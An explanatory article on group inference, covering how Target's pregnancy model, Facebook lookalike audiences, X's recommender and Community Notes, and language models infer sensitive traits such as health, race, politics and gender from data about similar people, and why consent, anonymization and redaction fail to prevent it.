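# Inferring facts about a person from data about similar people, and why privacy safeguards for AI do not prevent it

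## What does it mean to infer something about a person from people like them?

Group inference means drawing a conclusion about one person from patterns in data about other people who resemble that person. Insurers have long used it to price policies, and advertisers use it to choose audiences. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do something similar from a few paragraphs of ordinary writing. The conclusion may concern something the person has never told anyone, such as an illness, a religion or a sexual orientation. Most privacy protections govern what a company may collect about people, how long it keeps the records and who can see them. They do not easily cover conclusions drawn from strangers' records, because the person concerned may have disclosed nothing more revealing than a shopping list.

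### The Target pregnancy model

The best-known example comes from Target, an American discount department store chain. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a New York Times Magazine article, describes how two marketing colleagues asked Andrew Pole, a statistician who had joined the company in 2002, whether he could work out that a customer was pregnant, "even if she didn't want us to know". Birth records in the United States are usually public, so new parents hear from many retailers at once. Target hoped to reach women in the second trimester, before its competitors knew they were pregnant.

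Pole started with the store's baby-shower registry, where women had volunteered their due dates. Target already linked each regular shopper's purchases to a code it called a Guest ID, so he could follow how the registered women's shopping changed as the date approached. Around the start of the second trimester, they bought larger quantities of unscented lotion. In the first 20 weeks, they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc. A sudden run of scent-free soap, extra-big bags of cotton balls, hand sanitizer and washcloths suggested that the birth was close. Pole used purchases of about 25 products to calculate a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate the due date fairly narrowly. He then scored every regular female shopper in the national database, which produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

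The project certainly existed. Pole talked about it publicly in October 2010, more than a year before the article, in a conference keynote titled *How Target Gets the Most out of Its Guest Data* (2010). According to Abbott Analytics' *Predictive Analytics World Had the Target Story First* (2012), a blog post that summarizes the talk, the models added about 30% to the number of women the company already knew were pregnant, either from registries or because the women had said so. The details about the lotion and the 25 products come only from Duhigg's interviews. Target told him that almost all of his statements were inaccurate but would not say which. The outline is credible because Pole was describing his own work, but nobody outside the company can check the details. The article also doesn't give the number of women on the list who were pregnant. Its 87% figure is for a fictional shopper,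 Jenny Ward, whom an employee made up as an illustration.

The story that made the model famous is less well supported. Duhigg writes that about a year after Pole built the model, a man went into a Target outside Minneapolis with a mailer advertising maternity clothes and nursery furniture. It was addressed to his daughter, who was in high school, and he asked whether the company was trying to encourage her to get pregnant. The manager apologized, then called a few days later to apologize again. By then the father had talked to his daughter and learned that she was due in August. Duhigg attributes the story to one unnamed employee, and nothing in his article connects the mailer to a score from Pole's model.

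Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, reprints an account by Eric Siegel, who runs the conference where Pole spoke and who introduced Pole to Duhigg. Siegel calls the link between the girl and the model unsubstantiated. He has a stake in the reputation of the trade, but the article supports him on this point. Piatetsky also includes Siegel's less convincing argument that the father should have noticed nothing because Target hid its baby advertisements among unrelated ones. Duhigg reports that Target began placing advertisements for lawn mowers next to those for diapers only after test mailings had upset some women, and he does not say whether the father complained before or after the change.

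Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who has built similar systems for retailers, offers a more mundane explanation. Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, quotes him on the "huge false positive issue": newspapers do not report on the women who got coupons for baby clothes but were not pregnant. Perhaps everyone on the mailing list got them. Fung thinks the company included the wine glasses and lawn mowers because it knew that many recipients were not pregnant. The anecdote nonetheless appears in the research literature as fact. Blumenstock and Kohli (2023), in *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services*, write that Target discovered a teenager's pregnancy from her shopping, and they date the discovery to 2012, the year the article was published.

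### Two stages, two sets of people

Without the father, the case still has everything that matters about the method. It has two stages, and they can involve entirely different people.

In the first stage, an analyst or a computer program learns a pattern from people whose answer is already known. These people are the contributors, and their records are the training data. Here the contributors were the women on the registry, who supplied both their purchases and their due dates. The result is a rule that takes a shopper's purchases, x, and estimates the probability that the shopper is pregnant, usually written P(pregnant | x).

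In the second stage, someone applies the rule to a person for whom the answer is not known, called the target. She supplies only x. She need not have joined the registry or known that it existed, and the company can score her without looking up any contributor's record. It could delete the registry after the first stage and keep scoring shoppers for as long as the pattern held.

Pregnancy is a sensitive attribute, a fact whose exposure can seriously harm a person. Other common examples are health, religion, politics, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Buying unscented lotion is a proxy for pregnancy, an ordinary detail that correlates with the sensitive attribute and can stand in for it. A proxy doesn't need an obvious connection to what it predicts. Blumenstock and Kohli describe lenders in poorer countries who use phone records to score people with no credit history, because people who often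 make international calls, for instance, turn out to be more likely to repay. A single proxy is usually weak. Many people who buy lotion are not pregnant, and Pole's score needed about 25 products to be useful.

What an observer can infer from a set of proxies also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the attribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in every 100 female shoppers are pregnant, and that a certain basket of goods is ten times as common among pregnant shoppers as among the rest. Before the cashier sees the basket, the odds that a shopper is pregnant are 2 to 98. The basket multiplies those odds by ten, to 20 to 98, which is a probability of about 17%. That is more than eight times the base rate, high enough for a marketing department to find it worthwhile to mail her an advertisement. But Fung's point still holds, because about five out of six women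 with that basket are not pregnant.

With a language model, the developer carries out the first stage once, on text by millions of people, and anyone with access to the model can then carry out the second. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Memorization* that someone who wants to profile the users of an online forum no longer has to collect training data or build a model, and needs only the users' comments and a standard prompt.

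### Ties, similarity and difference

In the law review article *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) distinguish three ways other people's disclosures can expose someone, according to what connects the person who reveals something with the person it affects.

Some dependencies arise from social ties. A man sends his DNA to a genealogy site, and the police use his profile to find a cousin who left blood at a crime scene. They can do this because the two people are related. Other dependencies arise from how a person differs from everyone else. If nearly every applicant for a job volunteers a clean drug test, the one who declines looks suspicious, although he has disclosed nothing and the others have disclosed only their own results. Similarly, a bank's software models normal spending and flags the customer who departs from it.

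Group inference relies on similarity-based dependency, in which an observer knows that Alice has some attribute, sees that Bob resembles her, and concludes that Bob probably has it too. Bob doesn't need to have a relationship with Alice or stand out from other people. Car insurers reason this way when they charge a careful 19-year-old more because other 19-year-olds have accidents.

Natalie Ram, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, lists three kinds of resemblance that Barocas and Levy distinguish: the company a person keeps, traits that society already treats as important, such as age, race and gender, and traits that nobody thinks of as defining a group. The first kind is close to a social tie. Blumenstock and Kohli cite research from 2009 that inferred Facebook users' sexual orientation from their networks of friends. The friends had revealed nothing about the user, so the inference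 relied on the tendency of friends to be alike. The third kind includes buying zinc and large bags of cotton balls. A woman knows that she is a woman and may join others in objecting to how an insurer treats women, but she doesn't know that she has been grouped with other cotton-ball buyers, and those buyers are unlikely to organize.

### Four ways to find out about Hanna

Three other privacy problems resemble group inference because in each, a computer produces a fact that someone wanted to keep private. An invented example helps distinguish them. Hanna teaches piano in a small town and has diabetes, which she has not told her pupils' parents about.

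Suppose a woman described her diagnosis on a patients' forum under her full name, and the page ended up in a language model's training data. If someone types in her name and the model completes the sentence as she wrote it, the model has memorized it. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) defines memorization as when a model retains information tied to specific training examples instead of learning general patterns. Staab and colleagues stress that a model can memorize only what was in its training data, but can draw inferences from any text a user gives it. Researchers have concentrated heavily on memorization. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorization or with cryptographic protection for users' chats. Attribute inference shared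 the remaining 8% with two other problems.

It can be hard to tell from a model's output whether it memorized a fact about someone or inferred it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three models in 32 languages on real email addresses and phone numbers from their training data. When the largest model completed an address correctly, the prompt had on average contained about 90% of it, for example in the owner's name. Once the researchers kept only prompts that revealed little of the answer, correct completions fell to almost none. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and earlier work found that memorization grows with size, so the result may not hold for the models most people use. But a correct answer from a larger model still doesn't prove that it memorized the address. If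 a chatbot correctly gives Hanna's work address as her first name, a dot, her surname and the name of the school, it may never have seen that address. It may have learned the format from her colleagues' addresses, in which case the apparent leak is a small inference from group data.

Suppose that a hospital publishes patient records without names, and one row describes a diabetic woman with Hanna's birth date and postcode. A neighbour who knows both finds the row and learns the diagnosis. This is re-identification, which means attaching a name to a record after the name has been removed. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used a voter list to identify the medical record of the governor of Massachusetts. She also showed that postcode, birth date and gender single out 87% of Americans. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*,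 have since automated re-identification from ordinary prose. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers and set an AI agent to search the web for them. The agent correctly named 67% of the users, and nine in ten of the names it offered were right, at a cost of one to four dollars a profile. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most. Their method begins by profiling the anonymous writer, which may well involve group inference, but it ends by matching the profile to one particular person. It therefore works on Hanna only if she has left a record somewhere to match.

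Hanna might instead mention in a chat about teaching that she has to change her insulin pump between lessons. She hasn't said she has diabetes, but anyone who knows what the pump is for can deduce it. Staab and colleagues illustrate this kind of deduction from a person's own statements with an invented online forum comment that complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the comment's writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The distinction from group inference is not sharp, because a language model also learned about hook turns from other people's writing. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the inference would change if the people who contributed the data had behaved differently. If other diabetics had shopped or written differently, a guess based on Hanna's groceries or writing style would change, but her insulin pump would still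 indicate diabetes.

Hanna's supermarket runs a club for customers with diabetes, who disclose their condition in return for recipes and discounts. From the members' loyalty cards, the chain learns what they tend to buy: sugar-free sweets, a certain foot cream and fewer soft drinks than other households. Hanna has never joined the club, but her loyalty card shows similar purchases, so the chain's software estimates a 40% chance that she has diabetes. That score would be the same if the developer of the language model had removed her forum post, the hospital had not shared its records and she had said nothing about the pump.

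### What the usual safeguards promise

Privacy law and privacy engineering offer people like Hanna four main privacy-based safeguards, which work by limiting the collection, retention, linking or leakage of personal data.

| Safeguard | What it promises | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A company will not collect or use your data for a purpose you have not agreed to | The person whom the company asks |
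| Data minimization | A company will collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose | The people in its records |
| Anonymization | Nobody who sees a record will be able to tell whom it describes | The people whose records a company shares or publishes |
| Differential privacy | An analysis will give nearly the same results whether or not your data is in it | The contributors |

In the supermarket's case, consent and minimization apply to the data about Hanna's groceries but barely to the conclusion the chain draws from it. Anonymization and differential privacy would mainly protect the members of the club.

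## How does lookalike modelling work, and does removing sensitive data stop it?

The supermarket that estimated Hanna's chance of having diabetes was using a simple form of lookalike modelling, which scores a population by similarity to a supplied list of people to find others like them. Advertising platforms offer it as a standard product. In 2019 Facebook removed age, gender and several other personal details from the inputs of one version of its tool and left them in the other. Researchers compared the two and found that the audiences hardly differed.

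### From a seed list to an audience

Facebook has given advertisers three ways to choose who sees an ad, as Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018) explain in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*. They can pick attributes from a menu, such as being male, being 35 and being interested in tennis. They can upload a list of particular people. Or they can use the lookalike method, in which they upload a list and ask Facebook to find other people who resemble those on it.

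The list, called the seed, contains email addresses, phone numbers or similar details, which the platform matches to its users' accounts. In its developer documentation, which carries notices from 2021, Facebook asks for at least 100 people. The people listed don't have to be the advertiser's customers. Speicher and colleagues point out that an advertiser can build a seed from public data, because eight US states release voters' race along with their names and addresses, and more than 40 put criminal records online. The list needs only contact details, so if an advertiser uploads a list of people it knows have diabetes, the platform may not know what they have in common.

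The platform then gathers what it knows about the seed members and about everyone else, such as the pages they follow and the ads they click. These details are called features. Facebook has never published the full set. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) found only two examples in Facebook's documentation: demographic information and interests.

Next, the platform trains a model to tell the seed members from the rest of the population. Facebook doesn't disclose which kind of model it uses, but logistic regression is one of the simplest that would work:

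score(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, equal to 1 if the user has it and 0 if not. Each w is that feature's weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights so that seed members score as close to 1, and other users as close to 0, as the features allow. Features that are more common among seed members generally get positive weights, and features that don't help distinguish the two groups get weights near zero.

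Finally, the platform scores everyone, sorts the scores and applies a cut-off. Facebook let advertisers set the cut-off anywhere from the top 1% to the top 20% of a country. In the United States, the smallest option was about 2.3 million people whatever the size of the seed, so the minimum seed of 100 contributors would produce 23,000 targets per contributor. Facebook also refreshed the audience every three days while it was in use, so a few new clicks could put someone in it. The advertiser received an identification number for the audience but no names.

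Some advertisers don't need a list. Facebook describes a version that starts from a seed of people who responded to the advertiser's earlier ads, for example by installing an app, and updates the model as more people respond.

### An example with diabetes

Suppose a company uploads a seed of 1,000 diabetes patients to a platform with a million other users. The base rate is 5%, so 50,000 of those users have diabetes, and none of them has told the platform. The platform trains a logistic regression on the 1,000 patients and 1,000 users drawn at random. The trained model has a constant of −1.0 and weights of 1.4 for reading sugar-free recipes, 1.2 for following a foot clinic and 0.5 for being over 45. A user with all three features has z = −1.0 + 1.4 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 2.1 and a score of 0.89. A user with none of them scores 0.27.

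A score of 0.89 does not mean an 89% chance of diabetes. It means that, of the people in the training data with those three features, about 89% came from the seed. Because the two training groups are the same size, the features must be about eight times as common among the patients as among users in general (e^2.1 is roughly 8). If the patients are typical of people with diabetes, Bayes' rule converts this into a statement about the user:

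P(diabetes | x) / P(diabetes) = P(x | diabetes) / P(x) ≈ 8

The user is therefore eight times as likely as average to have diabetes, so with a base rate of 5%, the user's probability of having it is 40%. The platform can rank users correctly by this probability without knowing the base rate or having any users it knows to be healthy.

Suppose the company asks for the top 1%, which is 10,000 people, and their rate of diabetes is eight times the base rate. About 4,000 of them have diabetes, compared with 500 in a random group of the same size, and none of the 4,000 disclosed it. The other 6,000 don't have the condition, and the audience leaves out 46,000 people who do.

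The calculation depends on the patients being typical. If they all came from a phone app popular with students, the model would also select for students. A lookalike model picks up whatever distinguishes the people on the list from everyone else, whether or not the advertiser intended this.

### Facebook removes the sensitive inputs

In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organization, and other groups sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide their ads from people in legally protected groups. Facebook settled a year later and agreed to build Special Ad Audiences, a version of its lookalike tool for housing, job and credit ads that ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests and ZIP code. This removed some likely proxies as well as the sensitive attributes. In a segregated city, for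 instance, a ZIP code can reveal a lot about a person's race.

The ordinary tool remained available for other ads, so in late 2019 Sapiezynski and colleagues were able to give both tools the same seeds. They used New York voter records to make seven lists of 10,000 people, ranging from all women to all men. From each list they created an ordinary and a modified audience, then showed both the same bland ad for Google's search engine. Facebook reported that, with the all-women seed, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad using the ordinary tool and 91.2% using the modified one. With the all-men seed, the ordinary tool reached over 99% men and the modified one over 95%. Older seeds also produced older audiences, although the modified tool lowered the average age for the oldest seed by up to six years.

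These percentages don't describe the audiences alone, because Facebook also decides which members of an audience see an ad. When half the people in the seed were men, about 70% of the people reached in the ordinary audience were men. In another test, the researchers showed different job ads to one modified audience, built from a random seed. Men made up 66% of the people reached by the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence and 28% of those reached by the ad for supermarket jobs. When comparing the two tools, the researchers used the same ad for both, so the comparison is still fair.

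The test for race avoided this problem because it involved no ads. The researchers made a seed of 10,000 Black voters from North Carolina and another of 10,000 white voters. They also uploaded two reference lists, each with 900,000 other voters of one race. Facebook's planning tool estimates how many people an ad could reach and lets advertisers exclude a list. In one example, excluding the white reference list reduced the estimate for an audience from 397,000 to 360,000. The tool estimated that an ad could reach 81,000 people on that list, so the audience contained 37,000 of them, or about 46%. The researchers then used the same method for registered Democrats and Republicans.

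Speicher and colleagues had already proposed the representation ratio, which is the share of one group that ends up in an audience divided by the share of the other group that does. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and they suggest 1.25 as a reasonable threshold for calling an audience discriminatory. The table shows the ratio for the overlaps that Sapiezynski and colleagues measured.

| Seed | Tool | Share of the seed's own group in the audience | Share of the other group | Ratio |
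|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Ordinary | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | Modified | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White voters | Ordinary | 42.0% | 16.9% | 2.5 |
| White voters | Modified | 35.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 |
| Democrats | Ordinary | 51.6% | 31.8% | 1.6 |
| Democrats | Modified | 42.2% | 25.8% | 1.6 |
| Republicans | Ordinary | 50.0% | 28.1% | 1.8 |
| Republicans | Modified | 47.0% | 25.0% | 1.9 |

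Every ratio is above the threshold, and removing the sensitive inputs didn't lower any of them. These ratios don't show that the modified tool was generally worse, however. When the researchers repeated the race test with different random seeds, they found no statistically significant difference between the tools for white seeds and a small but significant one for Black seeds, with more skew in the modified tool. They also couldn't determine the race or party of most people in the audiences, because those people didn't appear in the North Carolina records they used.

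Sapiezynski and colleagues also tested the modified tool as an employer might use it, by looking for people similar to Facebook's staff. They generated 12 million possible Facebook staff email addresses, of which 11,000 matched users, and gave the list to the tool. 88% of the people reached by a general job ad were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Facebook reported at the time that 63% of its employees were men. This was a single trial, but an employer who trusted the tool to be neutral would have advertised to a group even more male than its own workforce.

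### Why the remaining details are enough

In the gender test, the all-women seed differed from the rest of the population mainly in gender. A model that predicts who is on such a list will give weight to any detail that is more common among women, even if its data doesn't include users' gender.

Weak proxies add up, as the 25 products did in Target's pregnancy score. For example, ten habits might each be 1.5 times as common among women as among men, and independent of one another within each sex. In an evenly split population, someone with all ten would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely to be a woman as a man, a probability of 98%. Real habits tend to occur together, so ten would reveal less, but a large platform can use thousands. Deleting gender from the data removes only one feature, and deleting everything that correlates with gender would remove much of what makes the model useful.

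Facebook had no race field to delete because, as Zang notes in *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, it does not ask users for their race. Zang tested both tools in January 2020 and January 2021 and found that both produced audiences that leaned towards whichever racial group dominated the seed. The lean was stronger when the seed consisted of people with racially stereotypical names or ZIP codes. In the most extreme case, 94% of the North Carolina voters whom Zang could identify in an ordinary lookalike audience in 2021 were Black.

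In August 2020, Facebook removed a targeting category called "African American (US)". Zang found that a category it kept, "African-American Culture", contained 75% fewer white users than the removed one. An advertiser could therefore still target by race, with or without a seed.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to retire Special Ad Audiences in June 2022, when it settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department. It also agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing ad with those who were eligible to see it, and reduces differences by sex and estimated race. Speicher and colleagues had argued in 2018 that an ad should be judged by the audience selected, whatever inputs the advertiser used. One drawback of this approach is that Meta has to estimate its users' race to check for racial skew.

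### How a recommender system learns politics

A lookalike tool starts with a list of people and finds others who resemble them. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and accounts a user sees, can end up sorting people by politics even without such a list.

Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, built a small recommender to see how this happens. They counted how often each of nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had shared links to each of 426,014 websites. The resulting table, R, has a row for every user and a column for every website, and most of its cells are empty. The recommender had to predict which websites a user would share next. It received no information about the users' politics, age or gender, or about the websites' content.

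The researchers used matrix factorization, a common method that replaces the huge table with two much smaller ones:

R ≈ P · Qᵀ

The matrix P holds 12 numbers for each user, and the matrix Q holds 12 for each website. To predict how interested a user will be in a website, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the website's corresponding number and adds up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the links people have already shared.

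The system has only 12 numbers for each user, so it has to use them for the patterns that explain the most sharing. People who share one left-wing news site tend to share others, and the same is true on the right, so it is efficient to use some of the numbers for these habits. If a user's numbers for two such patterns are 0.9 and 0.1, and a left-wing magazine she has never shared has 0.8 and 0.1, her predicted interest in it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A right-wing site with 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.18. The magazine's numbers come from other people's links, so those people are the contributors and she is the target, as in the diabetes example.

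When Faverjon and colleagues compared the 12 dimensions with independent estimates of the users' politics, two stood out, one high for users on the left and the other for users on the right. The method probably produced two because this version doesn't allow negative numbers, which makes it hard to put opposites on a single scale. As a further check, left-wing outlets scored high on one of the two dimensions and right-wing outlets on the other. Age and gender had little connection with any of the 12. However, everyone in the sample followed several politicians, and politics presumably explains less of what other users share.

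### The political dimension in X's recommendations

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, looked for the same effect on a real platform, in the "Who to follow" suggestions on X (formerly Twitter). X has published the general design of the system, which assigns each user a position in a 256-dimensional space, but not the positions themselves, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. They recruited 682 volunteers in France, whose browsers recorded more than 2.5 million suggestions between January 2023 and May 2024. They then calculated the positions that best explained those suggestions, together with who followed whom. They tested the result on suggestions they had held back, ranking real ones alongside 100 friends of friends whom X had not suggested. The top-ranked account was a real suggestion 72.5% of the time.

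The researchers then found the direction in this space that best matched users' positions on a left-right scale. The correlation was 0.887, where 1 is a perfect match. The best directions for age and gender reached only 0.562 and 0.384. With 256 dimensions, some direction will always match a little by chance, but when the researchers shuffled the political scores among users, the correlation exceeded 0.19 only about once in a hundred tries.

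The 0.887 figure is somewhat circular. The political scores came from which members of parliament people followed, and the researchers also used follows to reconstruct the space, so the same behaviour may have influenced both. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti respond that X's own system uses follows too, along with likes and other signals they didn't have, and that if part of the data is enough to reveal politics, all of it should be. Their argument is a good reason to believe the political dimension exists, but a weaker reason to trust the exact figure. The smaller French experiment helps because its recommender learned only from shared links, while the political scores came from follows.

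### Taking the political dimension out

Facebook tried to prevent the inference by removing inputs. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried removing what the system had learned from them. If φ is a user's position and w is the political direction, with length 1, the adjusted position is:

φ′ = φ − (φ · w)w

This leaves everyone at the same point along the political direction and doesn't change their position along any other. Other directions may still contain some political information, so the researchers repeated the step until no remaining direction had a statistically significant correlation with the left-right scale. They then generated 50 suggestions for each user from the original positions and 50 from the adjusted ones.

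The adjusted suggestions were about half a standard deviation more politically varied. The suggested accounts posted about much the same topics as those in the original suggestions, with a similarity of 0.948 out of 1. In a later article for a general audience, *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (2026), the two researchers overstate this result when they write that the change did not make the suggestions less relevant. Their paper reports that the adjusted positions contained 20.6% less information about which accounts X had suggested. They also measured relevance by topic, and no user saw the new suggestions. Someone who uses X to keep up with allies in a campaign might have little use for opponents who post about the same campaign.

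The method removes only linear traces of politics, which a weighted sum of the 256 numbers can detect. X's system compares users with sums of this kind, so the change affects its suggestions. A more complex model with access to the adjusted positions might still recover users' politics.

The method is also hard to apply in practice, because the researchers needed estimates of the politics of more than 8,000 people to find the political direction. A platform that copied them would have to do the profiling it was trying to prevent, which, as they acknowledge, European privacy law would hardly permit. They suggest training the system so that it cannot predict the politics of public figures, whose views are already known. This would avoid estimating anyone else's politics, but they report no test of it.

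### Community Notes needs the political dimension

Another of X's systems, Community Notes, estimates people's politics by design. Volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X once decided which notes to show by simple majority. It then switched to an algorithm that rewards agreement between people with different viewpoints, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) describe in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. To do this, the algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings.

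Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, give the formula that predicts how a rater r will rate a note n, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful:

predicted rating = β₀ + βₙ + βᵣ + θₙ · θᵣ

Here β₀ is the average level, βᵣ is how generous the rater is, and βₙ is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The last term covers viewpoint. It raises the predicted rating if θ has the same sign for the note and the rater, and lowers it if the signs differ.

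If the average level is 0.5 and two equally generous raters have θᵣ of +1 and −1, a note with θₙ = 0.5 and βₙ = 0 gets a predicted rating of 1 from the first rater and 0 from the second. A note with θₙ = 0 and βₙ = 0.4 gets a predicted 0.9 from both. X shows the notes with the highest βₙ, so it would choose the second note.

Nobody defines θ as a measure of politics, but it follows the political divide anyway. In the United States, θ was negative for 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress and positive for 94.6% of those on posts by Democrats. In all 13 countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, θ followed the main political divide among X users. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) adds that the algorithm allows for only one dimension by design, so its output cannot show whether a country has a second important divide.

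These estimates affect what everyone on X sees. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of notes about the election got enough support from people with different viewpoints for X to show them, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period. X could remove θ from the formula, but then it couldn't tell a note that both sides find helpful from one that is popular only with the larger side.

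## What do language models infer about people, and on what evidence?

Facebook and X learned to sort people by using records of what their users clicked, shared and followed. A chatbot developer doesn't need to assemble such a dataset, because the text used to train a language model already contains the patterns.

### Where the patterns come from

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next word in text by millions of writers, and knowing something about the writer helps it predict. Suppose a forum post begins "After my shift on the ward I had dinner with my". If nurses in the training text mention husbands more often than wives, the model will predict better by giving "husband" a higher probability. Its prediction then depends on something close to an estimate of the writer's gender, even though nobody asked it to make one. Spelling,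 slang, hobbies, prices and complaints about the weather can reveal a place, an age or an income in the same way.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, looked for such estimates inside four open models. Each layer of a model turns the text it is processing into a long list of numbers. The researchers wrote 2,500 prompts in which an imaginary user stated their gender, race and class, and trained a logistic regression, the method from the diabetes example, to predict those facts from the numbers. They then applied it to prompts in which the user mentioned only a name, a job or a sport. In Qwen3, a Chinese model, the gender the regression predicted for each job had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of women in that job in the United States. When the researchers shifted the numbers in the direction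 that marked gender, the model's predictions of the user's first name changed from men's names to women's. The model therefore uses this information for at least some tasks.

One of the four models, OLMo 2, has public training text, so the researchers could look there for the source of the associations. The more women the text described as playing a sport, the more strongly OLMo treated a user who mentioned that sport as a woman (a correlation of 0.78). This is what one would expect if the model had learned the association from its training text, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't retrain the model on different text to see whether the association changed.

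In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested how well language models could use patterns like these to infer facts about people. They gave the models real Reddit profiles and asked for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their top three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. They did this at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and in a fraction of the time.

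### A thousand ChatGPT histories

People may tell a chatbot more than they would post on Reddit, where they know strangers will read it. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories and gave their age, gender and country. About a third of the 1.24 million messages they collected contained personal information, most often about work or studies, followed by everyday habits. Only 1.5% of those messages stated the user's age, and 0.3% stated their gender.

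The researchers then tried to filter out messages in which users mentioned their own age, gender, family role, religion or background, such as "I am 25", using Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Questions like "How do I pay my loan?" stayed in. The researchers then asked the same model to name each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, with a short explanation.

For comparison, Zaman and Garimella trained a conventional classifier on the same people's messages and the correct answers. Llama scored higher on all three attributes without any such examples to learn from.

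| Attribute | Llama 3.3 | Classifier trained on these users | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The numbers are F1 scores, which combine two measures. For example, Llama labelled 237 users as women, and 181 of them were. Its precision, the share of its "woman" answers that were right, was 181/237, or 0.76. But the study included 360 women, so its recall, the share of the women it found, was only 181/360, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

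F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is 0.61 for women and 0.84 for men. The 0.76 in the table is the average of the two, weighted by the number of people in each group.

The model correctly inferred country for 81% of people, gender for 76% and age for 52%. Always guessing "man" would have been right for 66% of participants. On age, the model barely beat the conventional classifier. It did best on country, but some of those answers were easy, because text in Portuguese very likely comes from a Brazilian. It's also unclear whether the text still contained place names. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that software removed them, but according to their methods section they used that software only to count disclosures, and only in English.

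From only the first 5% of each history, Llama correctly guessed the gender of 73% of users. Llama is an old model by current standards, and smaller models did worse in a trial on 100 predictions per attribute. This suggests that the strongest models now available might infer more, unless their developers have trained them to refuse.

A group of 212 Indian participants also donated their Google and YouTube histories, which the researchers used to test whether the model could infer more sensitive attributes. Religion was easiest to infer from YouTube searches (F1 of 0.83), because many people had searched for particular prayers and rituals. ChatGPT histories gave the best results for education (0.78) and for how people had voted in the 2024 general election (0.52). The researchers had also asked about caste, but they chose not to test whether the model could infer it because they feared making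 caste profiling seem legitimate.

### Four stereotypes

Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of Llama's explanations for its answers and found four recurring assumptions. Llama treated questions about coding, Linux or finance as signs that the person was a man. It associated advanced technical skill with people in the United States or Britain, and it attributed fluent English to Americans when the text contained no local slang or mention of local currency. It also inferred that people who discussed modern software or wrote informally were young.

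The errors mostly fit this account. Of the 360 women, the model labelled 165 as men and gave no usable answer for 14. It mistook only 56 of the 697 men for women. It didn't correctly identify the age bracket of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over, and it placed some of them in younger brackets because they had discussed 3D modelling software.

The model got the country wrong for a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis, about 140 people in total. It placed only 113 people from the whole study in the United States or Britain, so the researchers cannot be right when they write in their discussion that it took all of these people for Americans or Britons. It placed about 60 people from the other three countries in India, and many of them were probably Pakistani. Still, more than half of its 200 wrong answers on country were "United States" or "United Kingdom".

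A model's explanation of an answer doesn't always describe what produced it, so the 600 explanations are weaker evidence than the errors. The errors could also have other causes. For example, a model that said "man" whenever it was unsure would miss many women, whatever they had written about. But a model could plausibly learn these assumptions in pretraining. A rule that fluent English means the writer is American may work well on forums full of Americans, but it will fail for a target unlike most of the contributors, such as a lawyer in Lagos who has used English all her life.

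### Why redaction removes only the clues

Each of these guesses combines a clue in the target's own messages, such as a question about a Linux server, with an assumption, such as that people who run Linux servers are usually men. Together they suggest that the target is a man. The model learned the assumption from the contributors, so deleting parts of the target's messages doesn't change it.

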